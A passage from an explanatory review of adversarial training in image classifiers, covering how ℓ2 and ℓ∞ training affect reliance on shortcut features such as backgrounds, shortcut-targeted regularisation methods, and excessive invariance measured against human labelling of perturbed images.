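ℓ∞ training can favour shortcuts too, if their values are larger. Suppose a single shortcut always equals three times the core feature. A weight of 1/3 on the shortcut then makes the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but the ℓ∞ attacker can add only ε/3 to the error. By the same reasoning, ℓ∞ training favours the core feature if its values are the larger ones. The artificial problem with 900 weak features had this form: adversarial training made the classifier rely on the strong feature because an attack of 0.2 couldn't reverse it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether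 that feature is core.

Moayeri and colleagues checked these predictions numerically with two core features and three shortcuts imperfectly correlated with them. The shortcuts' share of the sum of squared weights rose with the perturbation budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training. Under ℓ∞ training, the shortcuts gained weight only when their values were scaled up.

### Backgrounds in twenty ImageNet networks

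Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets to see whether real networks behave like the linear model. The set included one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared these with standard networks of both sizes.

ImageNet-9, a test set with nine broad classes, includes pictures in which the object has been pasted onto a new background. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a random class. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. Pasting alone doesn't explain the gap, since both versions contain pasted objects. The gap was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.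 A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds are on land and water birds are on water. Moayeri and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a new final layer on these pictures, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than in the standard network. This shows that ℓ2 training made the background easier to use relative to the bird in the encoder's representation. The result doesn't show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do, because they trained the final layer without attacks.

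Moayeri and colleagues also repeated the noise tests with more networks. Sensitivity to the object relative to the background fell as the training budget rose under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on a dataset with ten classes, but only under ℓ2 training on a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that the scale of the shortcuts explains the difference. With 1,000 similar classes, a small change may be enough to make a background indicate a different class, so backgrounds offer less protection against an ℓ∞ attacker. This explanation agrees with the linear model, but nobody measured the scale directly.

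A fourth test compared two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures, affecting object and background alike. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and rotations. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C roughly in proportion to the drop on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ObjectNet, it lowered accuracy more than the drop on ordinary pictures would predict.

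Moayeri and colleagues attribute the extra loss of accuracy on ObjectNet to broken shortcuts, but ObjectNet also changes how the objects themselves look. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, ℓ2 training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 10 percentage points on rotated pictures, compared with 4 on ordinary colour pictures. Unusual rotations could therefore account for some of the loss on ObjectNet.

### A shortcut that raises robust accuracy

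The last experiment in *Explicit Tradeoffs* instead tests how a shortcut affects stability. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five became greener, while a minority got the opposite colour. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the standard way on several versions of this dataset, which differed in how often the colour matched the class group. They then attacked the networks on test images with the same colour cues.

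Robust accuracy rose as the colour became more reliable. Clean accuracy also rose, as one would expect from an additional cue, but the gain in robust accuracy was up to four times as large. A similar experiment with brightness instead of colour gave the same result.

A colour cast of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255, eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker with that budget can't remove it. If a network uses the colour, it is therefore hard to change its prediction from one group of five classes to the other, much as it is hard to change a prediction of "cow" by the classifier that averages greenness. In this dataset, the networks with the strongest shortcut look best in a stability test. They would keep this advantage only as long as the colours matched the classes.

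Backgrounds had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on one version of ImageNet-9 at a time and attacked them on the same version. Accuracy was higher with same-class backgrounds than with random ones, and in nearly all cases the difference was greater under attack.

### How far the evidence against reaches

The most obvious other explanation for the background results is lower clean accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 75.8% to 56.1% when it was trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier research finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. A network that has trouble recognising the object may use the background more, however it was trained. Ruling this out would require a standard network with equally low accuracy, like the one in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional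 Neural Networks*, but the ImageNet tests don't include one.

Comparing the two norms partly tests whether low accuracy alone explains the increased reliance on backgrounds. Each ℓ2 network has an ℓ∞ counterpart with similar clean accuracy. At the largest budgets, for example, the ResNet-50 networks have 56.1% and 54.5%. If low accuracy alone explained the increase, both kinds of network should rely on backgrounds about equally, but the increase was larger and more consistent in the ℓ2 networks, as the linear model predicts. With ℓ∞ training, five of the ten gaps were larger, which is no more than one would expect if the training made no difference to background reliance.

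Results for other designs support the ℓ2 finding but complicate the ℓ∞ one. In a wider version of ResNet-50, the largest ℓ2 budget increased the background gap by half, while some ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory can explain why ℓ∞ training might ignore a shortcut, but not why it would make a network rely on the shortcut less than standard training does. They add that the less accurate networks had less accuracy to lose, which could shrink their gaps.

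The theorem covers only linear regression with unlimited data, and it assumes that the core and shortcut features are separate inputs that an attacker changes independently. A cow and the grass around it nearly meet that condition because they occupy different pixels, but the shape and colour of a bird don't, since they come from the same pixels.

Backgrounds were also the main cue in the tests on real photographs, whereas most of the evidence for adversarial training concerns texture. These results are compatible because an attacker can alter texture with a small perturbation. Adversarial training therefore shifts a network to cues that take a large perturbation to alter, including both the cow's outline and the broad area of pasture. The medical results in the previous section also fit this account, since blur and noise mainly damage fine detail.

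*Corner Cases* cites a study of ImageNet models which found that the data affected shortcut reliance more than the training method did.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines the case that the earlier theory did not explain, in which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a shortcut. Its data have two labels, +1 and −1, and two features, each drawn from a bell curve. The centre of the core feature's curve always has the same sign as the true label. The centre of the shortcut's curve has that sign with probability ζ and the opposite sign otherwise. A feature's separability measures how easily a classifier can read it, and is calculated by squaring the distance from zero to the curve's centre, in standard deviations.

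Analysing adversarial training directly is difficult because the perturbations change at every step. Wang and colleagues instead train two classifiers, one after the other, and compare them:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb every training input once against that classifier.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the shortcut matches the label only half the time.

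ℓ2 perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced test data or brought no consistent gain. ℓ∞ perturbations raised it in two situations. When the shortcut was only moderately correlated with the label, they helped across a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the shortcut.

A rough calculation compares each feature's average value over inputs labelled +1. If the shortcut's bell curves are centred at 1 and −1 and it matches the label 75% of the time, its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both features by 0.1, which is a larger share of whichever average is smaller.

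| Core centre | Shortcut centre | Shortcut matches label | Averages before (core, shortcut) | Averages after (core, shortcut) | Shortcut relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | falls from 0.50 to 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 2.0, 0.9 | 1.9, 0.8 | falls from 0.45 to 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.0, 1.8 | 0.9, 1.7 | rises from 1.80 to 1.89 |

The second classifier should give the shortcut relatively less weight in the first two rows and relatively more in the third. An ℓ2 perturbation instead changes each feature in proportion to the first classifier's weight on it. Suppose that in the first row this classifier gives the core feature 3.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. An ℓ2 perturbation of comparable length then reduces the core feature by about 0.14 and the shortcut by about 0.04, so the shortcut's relative size rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

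The analysis may explain why the ℓ∞ results on ImageNet were so mixed, since some backgrounds are probably easier to read than the object and others harder. But the evidence comes entirely from linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training on these data, with new perturbations at every step, and saw the same pattern. This supports the simplification in this setting. They don't know how to measure separability in real photographs.

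The calculations also kept the spread of every feature at 1, so more separable features always had larger values. The results therefore can't show whether separability matters apart from scale, the property that Moayeri and colleagues had already identified.

### Stability along shortcut directions only

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to any small change, whether it affects a core feature or a shortcut. An alternative is to make the network insensitive only to changes in the shortcut, including large ones. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do this with a method called SITAR, which needs no labels for the shortcut. It works as follows:

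1. Train a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its loss encourages each number to control a separate aspect of the image, such as colour or slant.
2. For each number j, compute vⱼ, the absolute correlation between that number and the label.
3. Add random noise to every number, with a standard deviation of αvⱼ, so that the numbers most correlated with the label get the most noise.
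4. Train the classifier to give the right label despite the noise and to give similar scores with and without it.

SITAR trains the β-VAE and the classifier together. For small amounts of noise, Pal and colleagues prove that the last two steps have roughly the same effect as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty ≈ α² · Σⱼ vⱼ² · (squared sensitivity to number j + a curvature term)

The sensitivities come from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the classifier's scores, so the method is a form of targeted Jacobian regularization. A number with a correlation of 0.7 gets a penalty 49 times as large as one with a correlation of 0.1.

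The first experiment with SITAR used coloured digits like those described earlier, with the link between colour and label reversed in the test data. One of the numbers had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, and changing that number altered the digit's colour but hardly its shape. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after the reversal.

| Training digits whose colour matches the label | Standard training | SITAR |
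|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 27.3 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 70.3 |

As a control, Pal and colleagues added equally strong noise to all the numbers, which did not improve performance on the shifted digits. The method worked only when the noise was concentrated on the shortcut, so making the network insensitive in every direction was not enough. It also failed when the β-VAE didn't separate colour from the other aspects of the image.

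Photographs are harder to separate in this way. On Waterbirds, with no mismatched backgrounds in the training set, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy (the accuracy for the least favourable combination of bird and background) from 23.9% to 31.0%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. With some mismatched pictures in the training set, and using the representations of a pretrained ResNet-50, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.3%. An older method that trains twice, with extra weight on the first network's mistakes, reached 86.7%. On tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training set, SITAR's accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for standard training, but the difference was smaller than the variation between SITAR's runs.

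Another approach is to train on visible changes instead of faint ones. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) repeats the relabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with counterfactuals, images altered to change the classifier's answer while still resembling real data. Networks trained on counterfactuals relied much less on shortcuts than networks trained on adversarial perturbations. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than that of a network with standard training.

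SITAR depends on shortcuts being more strongly correlated with the label than core features are. The coloured digits meet this condition by design, because Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. But Hermann and colleagues showed that networks can also rely more on an easily available shortcut than on a core feature that predicts the label better. In that case SITAR would put the most noise on the core feature and could make the network rely on the shortcut even more.

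## Networks that are stable when they should not be

Suppose someone edits a photograph of a pasture and replaces the cow with a horse. The classifier that averages green values still answers "cow", because the grass hasn't changed. This is excessive invariance, a failure to change the decision when the true class of the input has changed. Ordinary instability is the reverse. Let f(x) be the network's answer, o(x) the class people would give, and x* an altered version of a correctly classified image x:

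| | Network's answer | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | o(x*) = o(x) |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | f(x*) = f(x) | o(x*) ≠ o(x) |

The same picture can be an ordinary adversarial example or an invariance-based one, depending on which photograph it was made from. Suppose a network labels a picture of a horse "cow". The picture is an ordinary adversarial example if someone made it by altering a photograph of a horse, and an invariance-based one if they made it by altering a photograph of a cow.

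A network that relies only on a shortcut gives the same answer when the core feature changes but the shortcut does not. Robust accuracy counts this as success because it compares every answer within the budget with y, the label of the unaltered image, even if a perturbation has changed what the picture shows. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at any budget, while a network with standard training has 0% at 8/255.

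### Different pictures with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested how much a picture can change while the output stays fixed. They built a network that also runs backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers from which it can recover the image exactly. A few of these numbers are the class scores (1,000 of them for ImageNet), and the decision ignores the rest. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%. The attack has three steps:

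1. Run one image through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run a second image through the network and keep all its other numbers.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards.

The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. Jacobsen and colleagues could do this with almost any image. They got a similar result on an ordinary ResNet-152 by using gradient descent to match the scores approximately.

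The numbers the classifier did not use still contained information about the label. A second classifier, trained only on those numbers, did even better than the original. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the original left this information unused because the usual loss does not reward using more features once a few of them predict the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to the left edge of each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. Their reversible network misclassified 57.1% of those test digits, and 34.7% when they added a penalty for leaving information about the label in the unused numbers.

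A network that relies on this shortcut could pass a stability test, just as the classifier that averages green values could. If the added pixel is white and the other nine positions are black, no ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.5 changes the output of a classifier that picks the brightest position, although that classifier does not use the digit at all.

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change. Over such large distances, adversarial training seems to reduce excessive invariance. In the inversion experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, a picture had to change visibly before a robust network gave it another image's representation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 90%. They estimated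 that such images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the generated images still looked like noise, even for robust networks. The comparison between networks is also uneven, because the 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks, which typically give real photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%.

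### Digits that people relabel

Adversarial training can make a network too stable to changes within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits just enough to turn them into other digits. For each digit, their program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit. One version of the attack kept the number of changed pixels small, and another had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4.

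Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with ordinary ones. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. In the few-pixel version, 55 of 100 digits changed, and the successful alterations affected 26 pixels on average. In the other version, 21 of 100 digits changed at a budget of 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, and 88% of those altered at a budget of 0.4 changed class.

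The table shows the percentage of digits to which each of three networks gave the same new label as people. It includes only digits for which people's most common answer had changed.

| Network | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

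Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer. All the robust networks, even those trained with budgets below 0.1, agreed with people less often than the standard network did, and agreement fell as the training budget rose. The percentages are imprecise because each attack produced only 100 images, but the direction is consistent.

A network can be provably stable and still fail in this way. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on pictures that no longer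 show the original digit.

### When the budget contains another class

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is a general trade-off. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training for stability requires the decision to stay the same under every perturbation within a budget.
2. For some images, the budget contains a picture of another class.
3. Pixel norms don't match human judgement, so some pictures that still show the original class are farther away than the nearest picture of another class.

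By the first two premises, a network that meets the requirement must mislabel the nearby picture of another class. A smaller budget avoids this, but by the third premise it leaves out harmless changes that could still fool the network. No single budget rules out both failures, though too large a budget forces errors while too small a budget only fails to prevent them. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure without this mismatch is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure would make it possible to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled example.

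An excessively stable network can still do well on ordinary test images if the data contain a shortcut that is harder to alter than the core feature. In a simplified version of a model by Tramèr and colleagues, the core feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and always gives the true class, while the shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. At a perturbation budget of 0.4, a classifier that uses the core feature has a robust accuracy of 100%. At 0.99, an attacker can reverse the core feature but not the shortcut, so robust accuracy is 0% with the core feature and 95% with the shortcut. Adversarial training at the larger budget would therefore favour the shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a real example in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels helps to predict the digit 8 even after perturbations of 0.4.

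The second premise, that the budget contains true class changes, is the crucial one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues give a reason to doubt it for standard datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

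| Dataset | Usual budget, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and stable under perturbations smaller than r by assigning each image to the class with the nearest member. Such a perturbation leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the largest perturbation that tests usually allow.

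Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict, in response to Tsipras and colleagues' claim that they do. They attribute much of the conflict to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

This reply counters the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on images like those in the dataset, but it doesn't refute the second premise, because the nearest picture of another class may not be in the dataset. In MNIST, the closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, yet people relabelled 21 of 100 digits after changes of only 0.3. A classifier like the one in the theorem, stable up to about 0.37, would keep the old label on all of those digits. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements don't guarantee perfect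 accuracy and robustness on the full distribution the images came from. The measurements do show that very few images in these datasets would expose excessive invariance, which helps explain why ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

The MNIST experiments also used budgets three to four times the one in the table. Whether the premise holds for photographs at the usual budget has to be tested separately, by asking people.

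### How people classify attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the leading network on RobustBench misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people labelled the attacked images and then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

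On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. The attack caused most but not all of the errors, since people also mislabeled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack seems to have produced a recognisable picture of another class. Most of the others were too ambiguous to show any one class.

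The second premise therefore appears to hold at the usual budget for about 280 images, or just under 3% of the test set. A network with 100% robust accuracy would have to keep the original label on all of them, which would be excessive invariance. For the ambiguous images, no label is clearly right.

A network that classified these pictures as people do would score about 90% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. The similar figures suggest that the same images may limit both scores, but they don't show it, and the extrapolation covers only one family of networks. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%, so most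 of the gap between the network and people remained.

The human figure is uncertain because all three people tested were on the research team. It also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones, so the human ceiling may fall as networks become more robust. The study didn't test attacks designed to fool people, which might have lowered their accuracy further.

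Two smaller results also suggest that perturbations within 8/255 can affect what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a limited list of classes, picked the attacker's target label for two images altered within 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised over 80% of images perturbed at 8/255 as altered. The second result doesn't show that people misread the class, only that perturbations of this size aren't reliably invisible.

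### Budgets that take the class into account

One response is to keep a large perturbation budget but stop requiring the same label everywhere within it. At 16/255, an attack can make an image of a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still labels it "frog". In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.1% to 64.9%.

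Once the budget grows large during training, their method alternates between two kinds of attacked image. The first kind must also stay similar to the original by a learned measure of perceptual distance, and the network learns to give it the same answer as the original. The second kind has no such restriction, and the network learns to give it a mixture of its answers to the clean image and to a more strongly perturbed version. This improved robustness over earlier methods at both budgets. But the method uses the network's own prediction in place of human judgement, so it could reinforce the network's mistakes about where the class changes.

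Muthukumar and colleagues instead replace the norm with a measure that depends on direction. For an image x, they select 50 training images from each other class. For each selected image x̃, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat of a perturbation δ is

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖) ]

The threat is 1 when the perturbation moves the image halfway towards one of the selected images. If a selected image x̃ is 20 away in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length 10 straight towards it has a threat of 1. Random noise of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 to that direction, contributes only 0.02.

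On ImageNet, this measure distinguished changes that preserve the class, such as noise, blur and compression, from replacing a photograph with one of a different class. The ℓ∞ norm could not, because many harmless corruptions are as large in that norm as replacing the photograph. The new measure did about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance that is fitted to human judgements of similarity and is vulnerable to adversarial attack.

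The measure is weak at detecting subtle changes of class. A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so its threat is below 1 unless a selected image of another class is within an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5 from the original. Many of the deceptive pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found could therefore be rated as safe. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an exact version of the measure would never rate a change of class as safe, but computing it requires knowing the true class of every possible image.

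Researchers can avoid that problem with artificial data, where a formula gives the true class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) did this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network. As connections changed, all the graph networks tested kept their answers even after a node's true class had changed. For photographs, the practical check is still to show people the attacked images. Zimmerli and colleagues did this with an attack that overlays geometric patterns on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Six people averaged above 93% accuracy at every attack strength, so a network that changed its answer on these pictures was usually wrong.
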